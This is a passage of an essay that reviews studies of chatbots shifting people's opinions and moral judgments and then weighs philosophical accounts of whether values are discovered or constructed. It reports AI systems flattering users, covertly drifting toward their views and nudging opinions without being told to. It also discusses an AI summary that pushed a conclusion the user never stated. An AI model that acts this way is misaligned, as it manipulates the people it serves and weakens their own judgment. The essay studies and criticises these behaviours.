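Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, also tested an AI with no side to argue, this time in spoken conversation. They asked 616 people in Britain to rate whether feminism had not gone far enough (0) or had gone too far (10), before and after talking for about ten minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since retired. GPT-4o had no assigned position with one group, was instructed to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough with a second, and was instructed to maintain that it had gone too far with a third. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their views.

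Compared with the control group, people who talked to GPT-4o with no assigned position moved 0.37 points towards the view that feminism has not gone far enough. When GPT-4o argued for that view, people moved 0.96 points towards it, and when it argued the opposite, they moved 0.38 points the other way. GPT-4o therefore influenced people about as much when it had no assigned position as when it argued that feminism had gone too far.

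The transcripts suggest how a conversation could favor one side even when GPT-4o was not assigned one. In 73% of these conversations, GPT-4o introduced facts, statistics or examples that the person had not mentioned. It also seems to have been better at arguing one side than the other. It engaged with disagreeing participants' reasoning in 83% of cases when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, but in 25% when it argued that feminism had gone too far. It also changed the subject or hedged more often when arguing the latter. Frantzi and colleagues attribute the difference to a leaning that GPT-4o acquired in training, though they acknowledge that widely accepted arguments for the less popular view may be scarcer. Either way, a system that tries to present both sides can still present one more coherently.

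Frantzi and colleagues call the group without an assigned position "non-directive", but the model's instructions were looser than those in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. The model had to introduce the topic, keep the conversation going and keep its replies short, but it had no instruction to leave the conclusion to the person. Frantzi and colleagues also measured an opinion about one controversy, which is closer to a preference than to a value, and only immediately after the conversation. Some people may have felt uncomfortable expressing an unfashionable opinion after a friendly conversation about feminism.

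### A study that found almost no change

In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), people's opinions barely changed. The researchers recruited 266 Americans and gave each one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for their children. GPT-4o took the opposite view and debated each participant for at least ten minutes. For some participants, it also had personal details such as their age, occupation and opinions on related subjects. A control group read a statement of the opposing view and could search the web.

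On a five-point scale, answers changed by an average of 0.87 points after the ordinary debate, 0.93 after the debate with the personalised chatbot, and 0.75 after reading. These differences could easily be due to chance.

This contradicts the other two experiments less than it seems to. The control group had also read a case against their own opinion, so they met some of the same arguments. The researchers also measured how far each answer moved, but not in which direction. Suppose a conversation moved everyone one point towards a stricter rule, while reading moved half the people one point towards a stricter rule and the other half one point towards a looser one. Both groups would have an average change of one point, although only the conversation moved people in a consistent direction.

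The study was also too small to rule out an effect like the one in the voice study. That effect, a shift of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 10, corresponds to about 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. Jiang and colleagues estimated the ordinary chatbot's effect at 0.12, with a margin of error of about ±0.34.

The chatbot's role probably matters too. Motivational interviewing counsellors have found that arguing with people tends to make them defend their position, while a thinking partner gives them nothing to resist. If that explains some of the difference, an AI system that states its opinion could influence people less than one that only asks what they have considered. Jiang and colleagues' experiment cannot test this, because both of its chatbots argued against the participant.

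### When the system has a conclusion to promote

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans rated on an eight-point scale whether the United States should spend less or more on defence, talked to one of three chatbots, and then rated it again. One chatbot had instructions to persuade people to support lower spending, and another to persuade them to support higher spending. Both had instructions to appeal to fiscal conservatism, the wish to keep public spending and debt under control, without naming it. The third, neutral chatbot had instructions to ask balanced questions and avoid persuading anyone.

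The two chatbots could use the same value to support opposite conclusions. One could say that a smaller military budget reduces the deficit, and the other that a strong defence protects the economy. Someone who changed their mind in this experiment may therefore have kept their values and changed only their view of what those values imply.

Average support for defence spending fell by 0.44 points after people talked to the chatbot that argued for cuts, fell by 0.25 after the neutral one, and rose by 0.18 after the one that argued for an increase. Only the chatbot that argued for an increase differed reliably from the neutral one, although the paper's summary reports a reliable difference for both chatbots that took a side.

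We cannot tell whether the neutral chatbot moved people's opinions, or in which direction. Its reported average fall of 0.25 would mean it moved people more than half as far towards cuts as the chatbot that was trying to. But the researchers' breakdown by political group implies that 24 of its users raised their rating and only 17 lowered it. For the average to fall by 0.25, those 17 would have had to drop by more than three points each, and the reported spread of changes is too narrow for that. The experiment also lacked a control group that did not talk to a chatbot.

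Wise and colleagues also conclude that a chatbot whose values clash with a person's can push them the opposite way. Twelve of 35 conservatives wanted more defence spending after talking to the chatbot that argued for cuts, but so did 9 of 35 after talking to the neutral one. Among liberals, 7 of 62 wanted less spending after talking to the chatbot that argued for more, compared with 9 of 68 after the neutral one. These figures are weak evidence of a backlash, since some people change their answer whenever researchers ask again.

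### Moral judgments two weeks later

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, followed people for longer. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 young adults used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their judgment, and four with a chatbot that avoided the subject of morality. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated an act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5.

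Forty-seven people returned two weeks later. Their average rating for acts on which the chatbot had argued for leniency fell from 7.5 before the conversation to 7.0 straight after it, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Twenty-six of them had also rated some acts below 5, and their average rating for those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the acts in the comparison conversations hardly changed. The paper's summary describes the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were small enough to be due to chance.

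The design makes it hard to exclude regression to the mean as an explanation. Someone who rates an act unusually low one day will tend to rate it higher the next time, even if nobody has talked to them about it. The persuading chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and they would also tend to move that way by chance. The comparison acts started near the middle on average, so their average would not show this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation, but an estimate from 26 people is imprecise.

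The paper's title refers to moral values, but participants rated particular acts. If they had come to care less about fairness in general, we might expect them to want milder punishments for the acts they now judged less harshly, but they did not. The experiment shows more directly that people can keep a new judgment about a case they have discussed.

This may be why the effect lasted when the shift in Rahman and colleagues' experiment did not. Teng and colleagues asked again about the same acts, so people could remember the arguments or their own last answer. Rahman and colleagues asked about people's priorities in general, after they had moved on to a different problem. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) also found a lasting change in beliefs about specific claims, when conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. After Marta's conversation, her general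 concern for achievement or benevolence might return to normal by the weekend, while she went on believing that loyalty comes first in this decision.

### Writing with a biased assistant

People can also adopt a position without debating it. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), people wrote about a controversial question with help from a language model that favoured one side. Both their texts and the opinions they reported afterwards leaned towards that side. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) studied the same effect. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, most participants were unaware of the influence, and warning people about it did not reduce it. An interactive assistant also changed opinions more than the same suggestions shown as static text, which fits the finding that talking to a model shifted people's values more than reading a fixed passage.

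The researchers built the bias into these assistants, so we can't infer much from the experiments about how often an ordinary system would have such an effect. But the experiments are relevant to the part of Marta's conversation in which the system wrote and she approved. A person who accepts a suggested sentence has, in a sense, said it, and may then form their opinion partly from what they said. A system that drafts someone's value summary could influence them in the same way.

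### An agreeable listener

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to agree with users and flatter them. It became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that it said had made the model "noticeably more sycophantic". One might expect a sycophantic system to leave people's values unchanged, since it only repeats their own views back to them.

Frantzi and colleagues looked for sycophancy in their transcripts. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether GPT-4o had reinforced the person's opinion and avoided any real challenge, after checking Gemini's judgments against their own on a sample. Gemini classified 98% of the conversations without an assigned position as sycophantic, and 87% of those with one. People in sycophantic conversations felt more in agreement with the AI, enjoyed the conversation more and found it more persuasive, but sycophancy did not predict how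 much their opinions changed.

That last result is uncertain because fewer than one conversation in ten lacked sycophancy, which left little to compare. The margin of error, about half a point either way, is wider than the whole shift that GPT-4o produced without an assigned position. The finding that people moved towards "not far enough" is more informative, because the model led people in one direction on average even though it praised and validated almost everyone. A system can sound agreeable while disagreeing with a person's views, and the person may notice the tone rather than the disagreement.

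Sycophancy showed up differently in the debates on 50 topics. GPT-4o started on the opposite side from each participant, but by the end its position had moved by 1.2 points on the five-point scale, or 1.5 points when it had the participant's details. The movement was usually towards the participant and closed about half of the initial gap. Participants noticed that the gap had narrowed but greatly underestimated the change. A participant could easily believe that their opinion had survived a serious challenge, when the model's position had moved towards theirs.

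An agreeable system may also keep people from revising a first impression. According to Frantzi and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that sycophancy can entrench people's convictions and make them less willing to take responsibility. Most experiments in this area would miss such an effect because they measure influence by changes in people's answers. Suppose Marta wrote "I can't just leave her" and the system told her how caring that was. She might otherwise have qualified the sentence by the next day, after reflecting or talking to a blunter friend. If the praise stopped her, her answers before and after would be identical, and a researcher would conclude that the conversation had not affected her.

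To detect this, an experiment would need to measure people's certainty as well as their views, and compare them with people who had time to reconsider alone or with someone who questioned them. Research on everyday chatbot use gives another reason to look for it. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that the values a model expresses depend on the task and partly mirror the user's. If so, Marta might hear "loyalty" from an AI system partly because she had sounded loyal, and then take this as independent confirmation.

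### Clarification or persuasion?

Some of these systems were instructed to help people think, and others were given a conclusion to promote. Only Rahman and colleagues tested value clarification like Marta's, using an AI that left the answer to the person and a questionnaire about values. The neutral chatbot in the defence study had a similar role, but its users rated a policy. In the voice study, the model without an assigned position held an open conversation and was not told to clarify or persuade. The remaining groups tested persuasion, although Frantzi and colleagues told their model only to hold a position, not to win people over. None of the experiments followed people through a decision of their own.

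| Study and group | What the AI had to do | What people rated | Shift | Last measured | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Help people reason without recommending | Their value priorities | Towards personal focus, *d* = 0.37 to 0.51 | One task later, when the difference from readers had gone | Clarification |
| Frantzi and colleagues, no assigned position | Discuss feminism | Opinion, 0 to 10 | 0.37 towards "not far enough" | Straight afterwards | Open conversation |
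| Frantzi and colleagues, assigned position | Maintain one side | Opinion, 0 to 10 | 0.96 towards "not far enough", or 0.38 towards "too far" | Straight afterwards | Persuasion |
| Jiang and colleagues | Argue against the person's view | Opinion, 1 to 5 | 0.12 to 0.18 more change than after reading, within chance; direction not counted | Straight afterwards | Persuasion |
| Wise and colleagues, neutral chatbot | Ask balanced questions | Defence spending, 1 to 8 | Unclear; the reported figures conflict | Straight afterwards | Clarification of a policy preference |
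| Wise and colleagues, other chatbots | Argue for cuts or for an increase | Defence spending, 1 to 8 | Down 0.44, or up 0.18 | Straight afterwards | Persuasion |
| Teng and colleagues | Argue for a stricter or more lenient judgment | Immorality of particular acts, 1 to 9 | Up about 1.3, or down about 0.5 | Two weeks later, when the shifts remained | Persuasion |

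## Can putting a value into words both find it and shape it?

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor developed the articulation view, which holds that describing a value accurately can also change it. The experiments with chatbots compared people's answers before and after a conversation. If this view is right, a change in those answers doesn't by itself show that the conversation distorted the values it was supposed to bring out.

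### Taylor on desires and words

Taylor begins by distinguishing two ways of judging one's own desires. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, traces the distinction to Taylor's 1976 paper "Responsibility for Self", which Taylor revised as "What Is Human Agency?". In weak evaluation, a person weighs up what they feel like, as when choosing between vanilla and strawberry ice cream. In strong evaluation, they judge a desire as worthy or unworthy, noble or base. Meijer imagines someone eating ice cream on a beach who sees a child drowning. That person wouldn't have to explain preferring vanilla yesterday and strawberry today, but could hardly shrug off having cared about drowning children yesterday and not today.

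Marta's interest in the extra €15,000 may be mostly weak evaluation. "I can't just leave her" is strong evaluation, because she thinks leaving could make her sadder and also a worse daughter.

Strong evaluations depend on language more than tastes do. Marta can like vanilla without a word for it, but to see a move as a betrayal she needs some grasp of what betrayal is and how it differs from letting go. Taylor argues in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971) that the feelings people can have depend partly on the distinctions in their language. A powerful novel can make a reader aware of an emotion for the first time. He thinks we cannot neatly separate the reader's new ability to recognise the emotion from a new ability to feel it.

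Taylor rejects two simple accounts of how words relate to feelings. The first is that words only label feelings people would have had anyway, but a richer vocabulary can make someone's emotional life richer. The second is that describing a feeling a certain way makes it that way, but people cannot force just any new description on themselves, and others may rightly judge some descriptions that people gladly adopt to be self-deceiving.

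In *Cosmic Connections*, Taylor describes someone who takes their anger at another person's action for indignation, a moral response to a wrong (quoted in Carrigan 2024, *Seeing my response under the new description allows me to experience it*). They then realise that what really disturbed them was that the action made them, and their own failure to act, look bad. The new description corrects a mistake and also changes the feeling, which may rearrange itself or become conflicted, because it is hard to keep feeling righteous after admitting embarrassment.

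In the same way, Marta might accept "loyalty" on Thursday as the word for her feeling and admit a week later that she had mainly been dreading a strange city. She would have learned something about what she felt on Thursday, and she would no longer feel quite the same about staying.

Taylor points out that people's behaviour will change once they adopt an explanation of it that is clearer than their own understanding. A good summary of Marta's values could therefore stop being accurate because she accepted it. So researchers running before-and-after experiments cannot tell from the size of a shift whether a conversation clarified people's values or distorted them, though a shift that soon fades, as in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, is unlikely to reflect a lasting insight.

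### What is left to be wrong about?

If accepting the word "loyalty" makes Marta's attachment more loyal, the word seems bound to become true. Accepting "duty" would have made her attachment more dutiful, and that word true instead. According to the objection, a description cannot be mistaken if accepting it makes it true, so Taylor has given up discovery while still using the word.

The answer depends on how Marta's attachment before the conversation differs from her attachment afterwards. On the discovery view, a word is right if it fits the attachment she had before. If accepting a description is enough to make it true, any word she accepts will fit the attachment she has afterwards. Taylor's view lies between these. He thinks only some words will fit even after she accepts them, and which ones fit depends on what her attachment was like before.

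Suppose the system had persuaded Marta that she never cared much about her mother and only wanted to look like a good daughter. She might repeat this to a friend and believe it. But she would still lie awake when her mother didn't answer the phone, and drive over on Sundays when nobody would know. Taylor says we interpret a person's self-description together with the behaviour it belongs to, so we can recognise a description as false even after the person has sincerely adopted it.

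This doesn't decide between descriptions that both fit, such as "loyalty" and "love". Taylor gives a fuller answer in "Explanation and Practical Reason", where he treats reasoning about values as a series of moves from one position to another. A person can recognise some of these moves as gains because they clear up a confusion or take in something the person had kept out of view. The move from "indignation" to "wounded pride" is a gain, while the reverse would require forgetting something. But where two descriptions each take in everything Marta can notice, moving between them is not a gain in either direction. The objection succeeds to that extent, because Taylor can explain why some words are wrong for her, but not always why one of the others is right.

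According to Meijer, he also holds that strong evaluations can be judged by standards that do not depend on a person's desires or choices. So Marta could describe her loyalty perfectly and still misjudge what it requires, for example by giving up the post for her mother when her mother would be miserable to learn of it. Someone who doubts that such standards exist can still accept that Marta might misdescribe her feelings.

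### Making up one's mind

Taylor's Marta interprets a feeling, but the American philosopher Richard Moran thinks people often know their attitudes by deciding. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), he treats people as agents rather than spectators of their own minds. He takes up Gareth Evans's example of someone who is asked whether they think there will be a third world war. They answer by thinking about the state of the world, and hardly at all about themselves. They come to know what they believe by reaching a conclusion about war, without needing evidence about their own psychology.

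Moran calls this transparency, because the question about one's mind gives way to a question about the world. If it extends to values, Marta can answer "does my mother matter more to me than this job?" by considering what her mother needs, what the work would let her do, and what each is worth. The answer need not have existed before she reached it, and she knows it because she settled it herself.

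By contrast, a man in therapy might accept that he resents his brother because this explains why he keeps missing his brother's birthday. But he can't find anything in his brother's conduct to resent. He knows about his resentment much as he would know about a stranger's, and he can't yet express it as his own view.

Marta's reply that the summary was exactly right could express either kind of knowledge. She may have found it a convincing diagnosis of someone who writes such sentences, or she may have concluded that her mother's last years matter more than this post. Only the conclusion settles what she values, in Moran's sense. A follow-up question could help show which she meant. She has probably reached a conclusion if she explains her agreement by talking about her mother, but probably not if she talks about how perceptive the system is. This test isn't decisive, because people have argued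 fluently for answers they never gave.

On this view, an outside helper cannot do the central part of the work. A personality report, however accurate, describes what Marta is like, but she has to decide what to care about. The helper still has a good deal of influence, because she can only weigh what she has thought of. A helper can ask what a carer would cost, whether the employer would agree to remote work and what her mother wants. A helper can also point out that eleven years spent working towards such a post fit badly with the claim that professional growth can wait. Marta would then have to say whether those years give her a reason she had neglected or belong to an ambition she is ready to drop.

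Critics have complained that Moran makes people too rational. Moran (2007) replies that their picture of reason is too rationalistic, and that reason comes in many varieties, "some more articulate than others". This matters because the students who listed reasons for liking posters ended up less satisfied with their choices. On Moran's account, Marta does not have to draw up a list, and could make up her mind by spending Sunday with her mother and paying attention.

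Corbi (2007) argues that Moran draws the line between deliberating and observing oneself in the wrong place, and that much of what Moran treats as an interplay between the two happens within deliberation. Marta might notice that she felt relieved when the recruiter postponed a call. Her relief is evidence about her, but noticing it is also part of working out whether the job is any good, since she may be responding to something in the offer that she has not yet put into words.

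Some attitudes also don't change to match a person's conclusions. If Marta decides that moving is sensible and still dreads it, her decision hasn't settled the dread, and she has to discover it by observing herself. Her deliberation has to start from concerns she already has, and her mother's needs count with her at the outset because she cares about her mother. Moran's account is more convincing about the ranking she arrives at than about the concerns she starts from.

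### When the reasons run out

Marta might think carefully and find that the considerations favour neither option. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that this is common in life's larger choices. Two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not exactly equal.

Her main argument uses a small improvement. Suppose Marta judges that neither staying nor going is better. If the two were exactly equal, any improvement to one should make it the better option. But when the employer adds €500 a year, Marta is as torn as before, so the options can't have been equal.

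On Thursday night, Marta may well not know enough to tell which option is better. But Chang argues that the same thing happens when people know all they need to, as when someone has tasted a coffee and a tea, finds neither better, and would not be swayed by a slightly more fragrant tea. John Broome instead explains such cases by saying that "better" is vague, so it is indeterminate which option it applies to. If either is right about Marta's choice, she has no hidden fact to uncover about which option is better.

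Chang holds that people can then do more than choose at random. They can commit themselves to one of the considerations, and this act of will gives them a new reason that the situation did not supply. If Marta committed herself to being with her mother in her last years, that commitment would strengthen her mother's claim on her, and she would have more reason to stay than to go. If she instead stayed because the deadline had passed, she would be drifting.

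If Marta's options really were on a par, Chang would say that "loyalty to family comes first for you" is false as a report of her ranking. It could still serve as a proposal, but the honest way to make it would be to ask a question, such as whether she wants to put her mother first. Her yes would then make the statement true.

If people could create reasons at will, they could justify anything, so Chang limits this power to cases in which a person's existing reasons don't settle the matter. A helper would be most useful before the person commits, by checking whether those reasons really do leave the matter unsettled. A summary that ranks Marta's values after two questions encourages her to commit too early.

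Jean-Paul Sartre described a similar choice in his lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*. During the war, a student asked him whether to stay with his mother, who lived for him after his brother's death, or leave to join the Free French forces. Sartre told him that he was free and should choose, "that is to say, invent". Taylor discusses this student in "What Is Human Agency?" and objects that if the young man's choice had created the claims that his mother and the Free French had on him, he could have escaped his dilemma at any moment by declaring one of them dead. The dilemma is painful because he cannot cancel either claim.

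Chang avoids this objection because, on her account, the claims of Marta's mother and career already exist, and commitment only adds weight to one of them. But a smaller version of it remains. If Marta's will supplies the added weight on Thursday, she could withdraw it on Friday, and it isn't obvious how a reason she can cancel could bind her. Perhaps it binds her only while the commitment lasts, as many friendships do.

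### Wanting to value something

Marta's summary mentions only values she already holds. Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), studies people who are trying to acquire a value they don't yet fully grasp. Her best-known example is a student who takes a class in classical music because she hopes to come to love it. The student can't give the music's beauty as her reason, as someone who hears it could, and she may have to bribe herself to stay awake. But she senses that there is something in the music she is missing, so she isn't there just for the grade.

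Callard calls the student's reason proleptic, which roughly means anticipatory. She acts on it while admitting that her grasp of it is flawed, and expects to see it properly only if she succeeds. She doesn't fully hold the value at the start, or she would not need the class, but she isn't making it up either, since she can be wrong about the music. She learns it over months or years, and judges her earlier efforts by the standards of the person she is trying to become.

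Suppose Marta had written: "I'm not good at sitting with her. I get impatient and start tidying. I think I'd like to be someone who can do it." A system that looks for existing values might record patience or care as a priority, though she has just said she lacks it. If it counted only the reasons she could state clearly, it might leave out her last sentence. Callard would consider that sentence the most important thing Marta said. It gives her a reason to stay that she can only half explain, and more questions on Thursday night wouldn't help her finish explaining it, because she lacks practice.

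An aspirant is better served by someone like a teacher than by someone like an interviewer. The music student relies on people who hear things in the music that she can't hear yet. Similarly, Marta might learn more from an hour with an experienced carer than from any summary of her own words.

One objection to Callard's account is that almost any process of forming values leaves the person approving of it. A recruit to a harmful sect may also start with a dim sense that it has something to offer, work hard, and look back gratefully. The aspirant's own effort distinguishes her from someone who has been brainwashed, but it doesn't guarantee that the value she acquires is worth having. Judging that the recruit went wrong and the music student did not requires a view about the worth of sects and music, which can't be drawn from the history of how they formed their values.

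### What would a fully informed Marta want?

A defender of discovery can grant most of this and still hold that Marta has a real ranking. On this view, her real values are the ones she would hold if she knew everything relevant and had reflected on it properly, not the ones she would report now. Richard Brandt defended a version of this view in 1979, arguing that rational desires are those that survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what a fully informed version of them would want their actual self to want.

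Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines a general form of this view, which he calls idealizing subjectivism. On this view, something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, they would favour it after some process of idealisation. The "because" means that the improved self's attitudes make the thing valuable for the actual person, rather than detecting a value that was there independently.

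The view explains how people can be wrong about their values even if no values exist apart from human attitudes. One of Carlsmith's characters wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot. Another is passionate about a cause but would drop it if she knew she only wanted to impress a friend. The view is also consistent with the laboratory results. If the question about regret leads Marta one way and a question about hope leads her another, at least one of her answers is mistaken because it differs from the one she would give after full reflection. This holds even if she had no ranking in mind on Thursday, as long as the facts about her determine where reflection would end.

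All of this depends on reflection leading to a single result. In a 1988 paper on Brandt, David Velleman questioned the idea of vivid exposure to the facts. The same facts can reach a person in words, pictures or film, and from different angles, and the presentation affects what moves the person. Full information about Marta's move would include a photograph of her mother eating alone and a chart of how rarely Marta visits on weekdays even now, both of them accurate. To say which presentation is ideal, Brandt would first need to settle how much each fact ought to move her, which was the question he hoped to answer.

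Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that no single person could occupy the fully informed point of view. Knowing what one life is like from the inside can require a character that makes a person unable to appreciate a different life. A Marta hardened by five years of competitive management may be unable to feel what slow afternoons with her mother would mean to the Marta who stayed, and the reverse may also hold. Rosati also asks why someone who could combine these perspectives should have authority over Marta, who may not recognise herself in that person.

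### The same information in a different order

An invented model shows how the order of reflection could matter. Let a number from 0 to 1 stand for the weight Marta gives her mother against her career, with anything above 0.5 favouring her mother. She starts at 0.5, then spends a month vividly imagining each future. The month imagining caring for her mother moves her halfway from wherever she is towards 1, and the month imagining the new job moves her halfway towards 0.

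| Order | Start | After the first month | After the second month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring, then the new post | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| The new post, then caring | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

Both versions of Marta end with the same information and opposite rankings. More reflection doesn't remove the difference, because if she keeps alternating in the same order, her figure at the end of each round settles at one third in the first case and two thirds in the second. If she instead averaged her starting point and every month with equal weight, she would end at 0.5 in either order. Whether reflection converges on one ranking therefore depends on how people's values respond to experience.

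Carlsmith raises the same worry about much larger amounts of reflection, where someone eventually reads every book and has every experience, but in a different order. He also asks which experiences should count. He imagines a novel that reliably turns its readers into egoists without containing falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who knows this must decide whether her ideal self has read it. She might reasonably call its effect brainwashing now, even though she would call it an insight after reading the novel.

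Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right process. The first is to specify it without reference to the person, but the facts alone don't determine how much weight to give a strong intuition against a tidy principle, or whether to trust a calm mood over a passionate one. The second is to use whichever process the person now endorses. But people can be as divided about how to reflect as they are about what to value, and this approach would put their current opinion about reflection beyond correction. The third is to use the process they would endorse after ideal reflection. That is like holding a vote to choose a voting system without having said how to count the votes. This standard is also easy to satisfy, because someone brainwashed into new values will probably approve of the brainwashing.

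Marta could spend the night before her decision with her mother, with the colleagues she would be joining, or alone with a spreadsheet. Anyone who thinks one of these evenings would show what she really values is already giving some weight to tenderness, ambition or detachment.

### How defenders reply

Defenders can hope that different paths of reflection converge, so that the order of experiences matters less and less as reflection goes on. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that there are reasons for action only if fully rational people would end up with the same desires about what to do. Nobody can carry out the full process of reflection to check whether people converge. The evidence from brief reflection is discouraging, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers were no less susceptible to order and framing when they paused to consider other ways of describing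 each case.

A more modest reply is that reflection may end in several places, and Carlsmith grants that this could be good enough. Some questions about Marta's values could still have clear answers, just as some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make someone bald. If none of the selves Marta could plausibly become would abandon her mother without any care, then doing so would be a mistake for her, even if those selves disagree about other things. This preserves much of the discovery view, but not the claim that every question about Marta's values has an answer. The questions left open are probably the ones that brought her to the AI system.

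Railton's version helps with Rosati's worry about strange selves, since the informed Marta only advises the actual one and need not want the same life, just as a doctor who would hate to be a patient can still advise one. But if differently informed Martas give conflicting advice, someone has to choose which advice to follow.

Defenders can also ask for less idealisation. If Marta learned that her mother has been hoping she would take the job, or that the new employer allows three days a week at home, she might see that she had misjudged her situation. Calling this a discovery requires no elaborate theory of reflection. The case for idealisation is strongest where it corrects factual mistakes, and it weakens as the imagined process starts to determine which of two things a person values they should care about more.

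Carlsmith concludes that people cannot forever try to approximate the self they would become, and at some point have to create themselves. He still thinks imagined wiser selves are worth hearing as advisors, but that each person has to decide how far to follow them.

### Which claims can both be true

Some disagreements about whether values are discovered or constructed disappear once it is clear which part of a value each claim concerns. Others remain because the claims concern the same part at the same point in time.

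| Discovery claim | Construction claim | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Marta already cared deeply about her mother. | She first ranked her mother against this job during the conversation. | Yes |
| Her commitments already implied a ranking. | She worked the ranking out for the first time that night. | Yes |
| The word "loyalty" had to fit a feeling she already had. | Accepting the word made the feeling more definite. | Yes |
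| Full reflection would always lead her to the same ranking. | Her reasons ran out, and her commitment created the ranking. | No |
| Some words would have been wrong for her even if she had accepted them. | Whatever she accepts about her values is thereby true. | No |

Taylor's account needs the first three pairs. Idealising subjectivists who expect convergence disagree with Chang about the fourth, and the disagreement is not just about wording. Each side might be right about different choices, but they cannot both be right about Marta's choice on Thursday. If reflection would converge on an answer, her reasons had not run out, and a commitment made then might go against what she really values. The modest version of ideal reflection leaves room for commitment because it rules out some answers and lets Marta choose among the rest.

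Callard's aspirant is not a clear case of either discovery or construction. If Marta hopes to become patient with her mother, she can discover that hope in a conversation, but the value is not in place before the conversation or complete by the end of it.

The three parts of the system's summary therefore need separate judgments. The statement that Marta's mother matters a great deal to her is a report, and almost certainly true. "Loyalty" is an articulation, which Marta could test against how she behaves and feels over the following weeks. The statement that professional growth can wait was at best a proposal, because nothing she had said implied it, and it became her view only if she decided to accept it.

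## When is an advisor who shapes values legitimate?

If an advisor only reports a person's values, the report just has to be accurate. An advisor whose questions help settle what a person values must meet a further standard, because there may be no earlier ranking of the person's values to check the summary against. Roughly, the advisor's influence is legitimate if the person has no good complaint about how it worked, whatever she later thinks of her decision.

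### Architects and archaeologists

Economists faced this problem long before anyone consulted an AI system. American law made polluters pay for damage to lakes and wildlife, which have no market price, so economists used a method called contingent valuation, asking citizens how much they would pay to protect them. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) argued in *Valuing Environmental Resources* that people have strong feelings about such things but have never put them into dollars, so the survey creates the dollar figure it asks for. They therefore wanted survey designers to work like architects rather than archaeologists, who uncover what is already there.

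In a 1979 study, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people to judge how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society by saying how many times greater or smaller it was than a standard loss. The standard was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another, yet the groups gave almost identical multiples. They put a death caused by alcohol at 0.91 and 0.89 times the standard, which implies $910,000 in one group and $8,900 in the other. People had a stable sense of which deaths were worse but apparently no dollar figure in mind.

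An advisor who helps construct someone's values can still do it badly. Since there is no true price to check the result against, Gregory and colleagues propose judging the method by its process. Their five requirements concern surveys, but each has a rough counterpart in Marta's conversation.

| Requirement | In a survey about a polluted lake | In a conversation with Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Cover every kind of value at stake | List scenery, health, fishing jobs and so on before anyone gives a number | List what she cares about in both options before weighing any of it |
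| Avoid questions that people refuse to answer | Don't ask citizens to pay for damage a company caused | Let her decline to put a price on her mother's care |
| Keep out what is irrelevant | Leave out who is to blame, which the law ignores when setting the sum | Let her say whether her relatives' disapproval should count |
| Separate facts from values | Ask experts what the spill did, and citizens how much it matters | Find out what a carer costs before asking how much the money matters |
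| Ask the right question | Ask how valuable the loss is, not what people would pay | Ask what she should tell her employer, not only which value ranks first |

They suggest meeting these requirements with a form of decision analysis, which adds up weighted ratings much as the program did for the man with the bad knee. An analyst also checks that the answers are consistent. Someone who says A matters twice as much as B, and B four times as much as C, should agree that A matters eight times as much as C.

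The last step, sensitivity analysis, is probably the most useful one for Marta. The analyst changes the weights a little to see whether the answer changes. Suppose she rates staying 90 out of 100 for her mother's care and 30 for her own work, and rates moving 40 and 85. If care gets 60% of the weight and work 40%, staying wins 66 to 58. If care gets 45%, moving wins about 65 to 57. The options tie when care gets about 52%. A summary saying that her decision depends on whether care deserves slightly more than half the weight would be more honest than one saying that loyalty comes first.

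### A building code for preferences

Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, extend the comparison with architecture by calling for a "building code". They describe faults that can occur while people put together an answer, and offer guidelines for reducing them. One fault is a narrow frame, in which someone values a single good as if they had nothing else to spend money on.

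Payne, Schkade and colleagues later showed how hard this fault is to prevent. They asked people what they would pay for each of five environmental programmes, and people offered much more for a programme when it came first. People who started with preventing oil spills, which was valued most, went on to offer more for clean air, birds and salmon than people who started with protecting the red wolf, which was valued least. Telling people in advance that there would be five programmes did not prevent this. The researchers suggested that people practise by valuing another good before the one that matters. Even so, people valued preventing oil spills most however the researchers asked.

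Payne and colleagues add that the code must suit the purpose, which may be design or prediction. A survey meant to predict a vote should keep whatever will influence the voters, including their anger at a particular company. A survey meant for building a value people can defend should help them put that anger aside if they consider it irrelevant. Marta wants help with design. But a system that stores a profile of her to guess her next choice is predicting, and the same conversation may serve one purpose well and the other badly.

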